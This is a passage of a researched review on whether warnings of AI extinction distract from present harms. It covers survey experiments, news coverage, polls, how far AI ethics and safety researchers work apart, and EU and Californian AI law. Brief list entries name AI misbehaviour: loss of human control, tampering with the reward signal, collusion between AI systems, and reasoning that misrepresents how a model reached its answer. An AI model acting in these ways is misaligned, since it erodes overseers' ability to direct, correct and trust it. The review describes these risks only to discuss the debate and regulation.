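| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | < 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
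| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | < 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

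The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, so they were evidently paying attention. Six of the seven ratings of immediate risks also rose, though only one rise remained significant after adjustment. If the headlines had distracted participants from immediate risks, these ratings should have fallen. Someone who has just read that AI might be able to kill everyone may also find it easier to believe that AI can take people's jobs.

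Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, which looks for answers that tend to rise and fall together. Existential and immediate risks loaded on different factors, so participants apparently distinguished between the two kinds of risk rather than just expressing a general like or dislike of AI. They could still be wrong to do so, as Kasirzadeh argues, because the analysis measured opinions, not how the harms themselves are connected.

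### The fall in Study 2

The drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate risks is an awkward result because its adjusted p-value of 0.051 only just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. A slightly lower value would have counted as support for the distraction hypothesis, so it would be a mistake to treat this result as a clear failure.

Study 3 is a better reason for doubt because it had more participants and found a small rise on the same measure. Its p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15 points, so its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. That range excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but it doesn't exclude a slight fall.

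The difference between the studies may be due to chance, the participants' nationality, or the number of statements each person rated. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome. The participants in Study 3 were American and rated all of the statements.

The impact question may also be a poor measure of how bad people think a risk is. In Study 3, participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is odd if they were thinking about how many people each would hurt. They may have taken "significant" to mean something else, or given high scores to anything that sounded serious.

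The article's title therefore slightly overstates the findings. Its text more cautiously reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction, and Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A forum post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments do show that a few alarming headlines are unlikely to cause a large, immediate drop in concern.

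Hoes and Gilardi's study also leaves open El Louadi's suggestion that people may stay worried about present harms but become more willing to accept them. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policies and about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but they tested the distraction hypothesis with capability, likelihood and impact, which do not measure what people will tolerate.

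### Arguments about companies and donors

Many critics are less worried about what readers think than about what powerful people do. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the critics' argument from editorials, blogs and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
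- Technology executives dominate debates about AI policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders focus their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. None of the four effects is a change in public concern, so the critics could be right even if no reader's level of concern changed in the Zurich experiments.

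For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for this than talk of existential risk, and the money could also pay for work on present problems. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but talk of extinction may have little to do with their role, since executives are prominent in such debates in many industries, including tobacco and energy.

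On the third effect, Swoboda and colleagues point out that companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. In February 2024 Google took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. This is a weak counterexample, because a company has to address a scandal, and its response is little evidence of what it chooses to emphasise at other times.

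Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves. The argument works well against people who assert distraction without giving evidence of a cause, but less well against a modest version of the claim. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a company worried about bias might clean up its training data, which could do little to prevent some kinds of existential catastrophe.

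They rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who looked for signs that attention and money had moved away from present harms after warnings of extinction became prominent that spring. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady, and organisations working on those harms were still getting grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million over two years to DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, having given it $1 million over three years in 2021. The foundation's annual funding for DAIR rose from about $330,000 to $550,000.

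These trends are now in the past, and they were never strong evidence. Grants can take months, so some funding decisions may have predated the warnings. ChatGPT had also increased interest in AI in general, so searches for algorithmic bias might have grown even faster without the warnings of extinction.

### What news outlets report

Warnings of extinction could also crowd out other stories before readers see them. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language news about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o to pick out articles that described impacts of AI and to summarise the negative impacts. This produced 47,731 negative impacts from 16,312 articles by 157 outlets in 27 countries.

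To sort the impacts, they started with a taxonomy that other researchers had derived from eight government policies and 16 company policies. Two of the three authors classified 1,060 impacts by hand and added 16 categories, including existential risk and environmental harm. GPT-4o then classified the rest. The table shows the share of the 16,312 articles that mentioned each broad kind of risk.

| Kind of risk | Articles |
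|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as lost privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to about 115%, so some articles covered more than one kind of risk. Existential risk got the most coverage in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0% in each, and the least in Africa. It was also more common in right-wing outlets (9.1%) than in left-wing ones (6.8%).

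Existential risk appeared in only 7.2% of the articles, but that is enough to have displaced some coverage of present harms. Discrimination appeared in 13.0%, a share that could have risen to about 20% if every article about existential risk had covered discrimination instead. This is an extreme case, since editors might have replaced those articles with stories on other subjects, such as chip prices. To find out what editors would have done, researchers would need to see how coverage changed from month to month, not just a single total for almost three years.

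The percentages are also rough. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls and missing pages. Of the impacts they had classified by hand, GPT-4o put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. They left out six of their 12 broad categories because the model missed too many of the impacts that belonged in them.

### Which warnings move people to act

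If warnings of extinction hardly move people, they are also unlikely to distract them much from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes and surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages at random and chose the most and the least compelling.

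This method forces people to choose, whereas participants in the Zurich experiments could give every risk a high score. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk scored lowest overall. The abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics", but this is an exaggeration, because it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

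The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which are advocacy and campaign bodies. They want the public to demand stronger AI regulation, and they take the risk of extinction seriously. They advise talking about jobs and children because these subjects could build support for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They therefore had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last, though they had an interest in finding some message that works.

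Three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and one weak message can lower the average for a whole theme. The mental health average fell sharply because of a single message about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real. Calling a message compelling also takes much less effort than contacting a politician. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that extinction is so gripping that people forget about everything else.

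### Opinion in 2026

In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This question was about who causes the harm, so the 52% cannot be counted as people who put present harms first.

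AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about as many people said the same of protecting workers, so most Americans evidently did not feel they had to choose between the two concerns.

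Worry about more ordinary harms had also grown over the previous year. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete* (2026) reports that the share of people expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points over the same period, to 55%. In September, after warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected more harm than good, which it called little changed.

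The rise in concern about jobs is evidence against a strong distraction effect, but polls cannot rule out a weaker one. Layoffs and new products also affect what people think about AI, and concern might have risen further without the warnings.

The wording of a question also matters a lot. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that only 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 84% for misinformation and 83% for privacy. YouGov asked whether a technology *will* cause the end, while Quinnipiac asked whether future AI *could potentially* threaten survival, which is much easier to agree with.

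Believing that AI could cause extinction does not make it a priority either. In a May and June poll of 3,008 registered voters, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not name AI. A belief that people give so little priority seems unlikely to distract them from bias or privacy.

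### What better studies could show

Five headlines are few compared with the hundreds of warnings that someone who follows the news may read in a year. The effects of repeated warnings could build up or wear off, as most of the persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did. Researchers could test this by giving people different selections of news for several months and periodically asking how concerned they are about bias and privacy. Velez and colleagues' eight-week chatbot experiment suggests that a study of this length is practical.

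The content of the warnings may matter as much as their number. Swoboda and colleagues think it more plausible that a warning distracts people from current harms when it explicitly plays those harms down. Hinton came close to doing this when he contrasted his own concerns with Gebru's. An experiment could show one group a plain warning of extinction and another the same warning with an added sentence dismissing bias as a minor problem. If only the second group became less concerned about bias, people who warn of extinction could avoid the effect by leaving out such sentences.

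A better outcome measure would require participants to make trade-offs. For example, they could divide a real donation between a group that fights algorithmic bias, a group that works on extinction risk and a malaria charity. If the warnings shifted money from the malaria charity to the extinction risk group while the bias group's share stayed the same, they would be drawing resources from another cause rather than from work on present AI harms.

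*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey about a longer exposure than headlines, a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The survey examined how the audience's views of existential risk and its priority changed. The same design could test whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms if the survey also asked about those harms and included a similar audience at a talk on another subject.

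None of these experiments would reveal what editors or donors do, because they decide with colleagues, budgets and competitors in mind. Researchers could instead compare institutions over time. Suppose that some foundations start to fund work on extinction, and their yearly grants for work on bias fall from $10 million to $9 million. Similar foundations that ignore extinction raise their grants for work on bias from $10 million to $12 million. The estimated effect, in millions of dollars, is the difference between the two changes:

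(9 − 10) − (12 − 10) = −3

The first group gives $3 million less than expected, although its own grants fell by only $1 million. This estimate depends on both groups otherwise changing in the same way, which would be doubtful if, say, the first group had already been losing interest in bias. Researchers could check the assumption against grants from several earlier years. They could also use the same method to compare newspapers that covered the 2023 extinction statement heavily with those that covered it little.

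Legislatures are harder to compare because each has its own politics and may pass only one major AI law in a decade, so the history of individual bills is a better guide.

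## How far researchers on the two sides work apart

AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly write papers with colleagues from their own side, and very few of their papers discuss the other side's views. Two large studies document this, but the size of the gap they find depends heavily on how they sort papers and authors. Neither shows that the distinction between existential and other risks caused the gap.

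Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a talk that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave in November 2022, soon after he started working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson said that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Papers are better evidence of how far the two sides work apart, because a few prominent people can quarrel in public while everyone else collaborates.

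### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or safety. The researchers searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition", and found 11,831 papers that matched at least one.

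The keywords also matched many irrelevant papers, so a language model screened the titles and abstracts and removed papers whose main topic was neither ethics nor safety. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. On a sample of 120 decisions, one human annotator agreed with the model 91% of the time and another 94%.

Roytburg and Miller then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of collaborations that connect two authors on the same side. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, this share was 83.1%. About 47% of collaborations were between two safety authors, 36% were between two ethics authors, and 17% were between a safety author and an ethics author.

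If authors had picked their collaborators at random, about half of the collaborations would have stayed on one side. To test whether chance could explain the higher real share, Roytburg and Miller used two null models, which are randomized versions of the network. In one, they kept every collaboration but assigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of collaborators but randomized who worked with whom. They ran each model 1,000 times and found that the real network had clearly more same-side collaboration than chance would produce (p < 0.01).

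### What the labels do to the result

A paper counts as pure safety if it matches only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matches only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matches both. Only 9.5% of papers are mixed. But "explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, and a researcher who wants to know why a loan model rejected an applicant could use either word.

There is no agreed boundary that would settle such cases. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Most ethics papers would then count as safety papers too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field.

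Authors are harder to sort than papers. Of those with at least two papers, 27% are pure safety, 22% are pure ethics and 51% are mixed, meaning they have touched on topics from both lists. That share is hard to reconcile with two isolated communities, but the threshold for counting as mixed is low, since a single ethics keyword in ten safety papers is enough.

The mixed authors also complicate the 83.1% figure, which Roytburg and Miller describe as the share of collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one side. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, the paper would have to match at least one keyword, so at least one of them would no longer be pure. If the calculation included only pure authors, no collaboration could cross the divide, and homophily would be 100%.

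The 17 in every 100 collaborations that cross between the sides must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the calculation apparently assigns to the side they lean towards. The published percentages also don't allow for mixed authors as a separate group. More accurately, about five in six collaborations are between people who lean the same way.

Even that is probably too high, because two people's joint papers also help determine their labels. Two colleagues whose only papers are two joint ones will always get the same label. Neither null model corrects for this, since both break the connection between authors' labels and their shared papers. A fairer test would label each author in a pair using only the papers written without the other.

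The abstract also reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides, but the detailed results are about authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and 88.1% of these chains passed through the 5% of authors with the most collaborators, some 230 people. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Well-connected people are on most of the chains in this network however the labels are assigned, so the concentration is little evidence of anything specific to ethics and safety.

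A chain of five steps or fewer connects 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random, so there is some extra distance between the sides. Chains this short connect 23.6% of safety pairs but only 15.0% of ethics pairs. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly easier to link to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, so the ethics side looks more like a scattered group than a closed community.

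### How often papers discuss the other field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines whether researchers in the two fields read and answer each other's work, which co-authorship cannot show. It covers 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics papers are the proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined 383 papers from their earlier review with work from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research.

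A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, or the tensions between the fields. Integration measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Combining the scores gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,392 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
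| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

In coexistence papers, researchers include both fields' concerns but avoid their disagreements. In bridging papers, they discuss the disagreements and look for ways to work together, while in confrontational papers they mainly try to discredit the other side.

Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, and safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers. Safety researchers aren't necessarily more conciliatory, because the study left out blog posts, where they do much of their arguing, while the ethics conferences publish a lot of social criticism.

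The small categories are also sensitive to classification mistakes. A human check of 272 papers gave agreement scores of 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Those scores are reasonable for this kind of judgement. But if the model had misclassified one in 100 of the papers it labelled disengaged, 34 papers would belong in other modes, which is more than the whole confrontational group.

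### Refusal or specialisation

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage with the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot show whether a lack of engagement was deliberate. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, and the next lowest if it only cites that field in passing. They also instructed the model not to count covering the other field's topics as engagement by itself. A safety paper that presented a way to reduce racial bias in a chatbot would therefore get one of the two lowest scores unless it also discussed what ethics researchers think.

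Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Roughly a third of all papers do, and most of these must be among the 95.4%. Disengaged papers also share some subject matter with the other side. When an annotator could choose from both fields' lists of risks and remedies, 28% of the categories chosen for disengaged safety papers came from the ethics list, and 17% of those chosen for disengaged ethics papers came from the safety list.

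Only the 91 bridging and confrontational papers, about 2.6% of the total, discuss the other side's priorities at any length. Ordinary specialisation probably explains much of this. A paper about mislabelled training images has no more reason to discuss the ethics community's priorities than a paper about heart valves has to discuss whether hospitals should spend more on cancer. To show that ethics and safety are unusually separate, researchers would need to know whether the share is higher between other neighbouring fields, such as computer security and databases.

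Evidence that researchers overlook results they need would better show that the separation is harmful. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports such a complaint about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Some researchers in language processing say that newcomers from the safety community ignore mainstream academic venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. Language processing is not AI ethics, but a study could look for the same pattern in, for example, safety and ethics papers that test chatbots for harmful answers.

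### What each side studies

In the earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give evidence that most safety research is about risks other than extinction. In November 2023 they searched two academic databases for AI papers containing variants of "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers by following citations, and kept 383. They sorted these by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails because some of its training data is wrong. The smallest group dealt with undesirable behaviour, and included papers on systems that resist correction and the few papers directly about existential risk.

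The review found a large body of peer-reviewed safety research on ordinary failures, often in classifiers that do a single job. In the four-way grid, much of this work would be in the same box as the biased loan model. The review doesn't show how much the safety community as a whole cares about extinction, because the search term "robust" must have favoured papers about noise, and the review left out online forums and most preprints, where a lot of writing about advanced AI appears.

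These 383 papers make up more than a fifth of the safety half of the 2026 study, so some of the disengagement in that half comes from engineers who may not see themselves as part of either camp.

In the larger set, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found some risks that almost only one field studies and others that both do. The table gives examples:

| Almost only ethics | Both fields | Almost only safety |
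|---|---|---|
| Unequal effects of climate and environmental damage | Models that nobody can explain | AI that repeatedly improves itself |
| Software that manages workers | Unreliable benchmarks | Tampering with the reward signal that trains an agent |
| No way to challenge an automated decision | Weak governance | Collusion between AI systems |
| Data collection without consent | Malicious use | Written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer |

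The outer columns partly fit the usual pairing, since self-improving AI is a standard step in arguments about extinction and workplace software is not. The middle column does not, because poor benchmarks make hiring tools hard to assess, as well as systems that might escape control.

Even when researchers in the two fields study the same topic, they often have different goals. Ethics researchers ask whether rejected applicants get explanations they can act on. Safety researchers more often want to understand a model's internal workings so that they can monitor or control it. An explanation in terms of artificial neurons might satisfy safety researchers but be useless to an applicant.

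The titles and abstracts of the two sets have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. This could mean the fields are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may also be making all scientific prose more similar.

Working apart matters most when one side's remedy causes a problem that the other side studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a 2021 paper noting that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models had biased the models against marginalised groups. A team that tested such a method only for how much it reduced toxic speech would miss the bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

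### Funding, venues and training

The two large studies cannot confirm that the classification itself causes the separation, because neither sorted its papers by how general the system was or by whether humanity could recover from the harm. The classification may still contribute, since people who believe that bias and extinction are different kinds of problem may see little reason to work together. In Roytburg and Miller's keyword list, however, only one of the eight groups of safety terms concerns catastrophic and existential outcomes. The gap they measured is between topics such as jailbreaking and topics such as unfair lending, and society could recover from most of the harms on both sides.

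Roytburg and Miller suggest that two disagreements lie behind the gap, the charge that existential risk distracts from present harms and engineers' complaint that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a model. Yet they conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the fields' topics overlap so much. Both explanations are plausible, but their data on who worked with whom don't show the reasons for the gap.

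The history of the safety community supports the social explanation. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace how it maintains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. Their opening example is a student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and ends up building language models at a technology company. Someone who follows this path may have made most of their professional contacts before writing a first paper.

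Money helped the community grow. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of its organisations and projects through the FTX Future Fund, which closed after his company went bankrupt. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Donors from the same circle also pay for programmes that train new safety researchers. Applications to one of these, MATS, rose about twentyfold in three years. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication had no obvious financial reason to criticise this arrangement.

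Where researchers publish also keeps them apart. Many safety researchers post their findings on the forum LessWrong because conferences take months to publish. The AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues. Their usual reasons, none of them an objection to AI ethics, were that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write academic papers, or were too busy. Neither large study covers forum posts, so both miss some of the people most cut off from academic research and may understate the separation.

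Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the ethics community in depth. Without a comparable history of that community, nobody can tell whether safety is unusually closed or whether ethics researchers also get their jobs, grants and friends from a small circle. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not study funding or the sociology of the communities, though they think these may be the main causes of open hostility. They also ask whether some of the tension comes from the two fields drawing on different disciplines.

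Funding and classification partly overlap as explanations. Donors who think extinction is the most important risk fund organisations that work on it, and those organisations' employees then write papers with one another. The classification can therefore keep researchers apart even if they never think about it. It seems less likely to do so by directly discouraging them from studying the other side's subjects, since half of the authors with more than one paper have worked on topics from both lists.

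The collapse of the FTX Future Fund could help test whether funding keeps the two sides apart, because some organisations lost money for reasons unrelated to their research. If funding did keep them apart, staff at those organisations should have begun to collaborate with ethics researchers more often than staff at similar organisations that kept their grants. ChatGPT's release in the same month as the bankruptcy complicates the test, because it changed what almost everyone in both fields was working on. But it affected both groups of organisations, so comparing them would remove at least part of its influence.

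## How laws and public bodies sort AI by scope and severity

Several laws now treat general-purpose AI models separately from systems that do one job. No law discussed here distinguishes existential risks, meaning harms from which humanity could not recover, from other risks. Lawmakers instead write about "systemic" or "catastrophic" risk, and some set the threshold at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. A dangerous specialised system can fall outside a law's categories if its use is not listed.

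### The European Union's two tracks

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by the risks of using them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, before the final text appeared in July 2024. The Act therefore classifies systems mostly by how people use them, and general-purpose models by what they can do.

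The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The next level covers high-risk uses, including sorting job applicants' CVs, marking exams and scoring people's credit. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage algorithm would be high-risk because it scores credit, and so would a chatbot if a bank used it for the same job. The high-risk category therefore covers specific areas of use, which is slightly different from covering domain-specific systems.

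The other track covers general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of these models must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

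A model belongs in this stricter group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also place a model trained with fewer operations in the group. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

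One product can fall under both tracks. The European Commission explains in its guidance on AI agents that an agent may be high-risk because of its use, while the model it runs on may count as a systemic risk because of the model's autonomy or access to tools. If a bank had such an agent decide mortgage applications, the bank and the agent's maker would be responsible for the lending, and the model's developer would be responsible for the wider risks.

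The compute threshold is easy to check, but it tends to become a poorer measure of how advanced a model is over time. A model's training total stays the same as competitors release better models, so an older model can remain above the threshold after falling behind the frontier. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page carries a 2025 statement by the independent experts who chaired the drafting of guidance for these models. They had assumed that the stricter duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. The Commission can change the threshold, though the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026 still had 10²⁵.

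### What counts as a systemic risk

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the models.

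None of these conditions requires the harm to be permanent. One example in the Act's introductory recitals is a chain reaction that affects an entire city, which is far less severe than human extinction.

The experts' guidance became part of a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply. The code lists difficulty of reversal, along with speed and reach, as a feature that contributes to a systemic risk, but not as an essential one. Both an extinction risk and a risk from which society would recover in a few years could therefore qualify as systemic.

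The code names four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

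CSET notes that providers must always assess these four risks and must also identify any others that their models pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. The code's examples of other risks include discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power, environmental damage and "non-human welfare". A provider can therefore treat bias as a systemic risk of a general model, even though general systems are usually paired with existential risk. But the four risks that providers must always assess are mostly ones that people associate with catastrophe.

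Researchers read "systemic risk" even more widely. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues (2024) adopted the Act's definition and searched three academic databases for work on large-scale harm from AI. Three reviewers screened the 1,452 unique results and kept 86. From a quick reading of these, Uuk and colleagues drew up 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare.

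Some of this breadth comes from the search terms, which ranged from "extinction risk" to "societal impact". Many of the documents had not been peer reviewed, and Uuk and colleagues take no position on how plausible any of the risks are. So the 13 categories show how academics use the idea of large-scale harm, and a company checking its legal duties would need a narrower list.

The narrowing comes mainly from the Act's requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A small model can discriminate against loan applicants just as a large one can, so a provider might argue that discrimination is never specific to frontier models. But the recitals name harmful bias as an example of what general-purpose models may cause. The chairs of the drafting group wanted the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to frontier-specific risks. If it did, several of Uuk and colleagues'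 categories would largely fall outside the duties, including the environment, since data centres use electricity whether or not they run frontier models.

Uuk and colleagues also list 50 sources of systemic risk, including algorithmic monoculture. But the loan model that eight banks shared is narrow, so the resulting risk would not count as systemic under the Act, however many banks used the model.

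Uuk and colleagues observe that systemic risks are usually cumulative and resemble climate change more than sudden events. This is close to Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, although Uuk and colleagues do not require the accumulation to end in an existential catastrophe.

### Later dates for high-risk systems

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply a year later, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline.

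The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as lending and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A European bank with a biased loan model will therefore face its duties under the Act 28 months after the developers of the largest models began to face theirs. However, discrimination and data protection law already apply to the bank.

The rules for frontier models went ahead and the rules for everyday discrimination did not. The recorded reasons are practical, though the outcome resembles what the distraction hypothesis would predict for regulation. The Act relies on technical standards to specify in detail how companies can comply, and the European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first of the standards, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

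The politics of competitiveness also mattered. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, describes the language of "simplification" and "burden reduction" around the amendment. She thinks the high-risk rules are too demanding and that the EU postponed them without fixing them. The missing standards and the complaints about cost are both unrelated to extinction. The same amendment also addressed a present harm by banning, from December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

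### California and New York

Most American state AI laws and proposals deal with ordinary harms such as bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts them with New York's law on powerful models. California enacted the first state law of this newer type, SB 53, in September 2025.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), distinguishes general AI systems from domain-specific ones. The law covers frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model must have a broad training data set, be "designed for generality of output" and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

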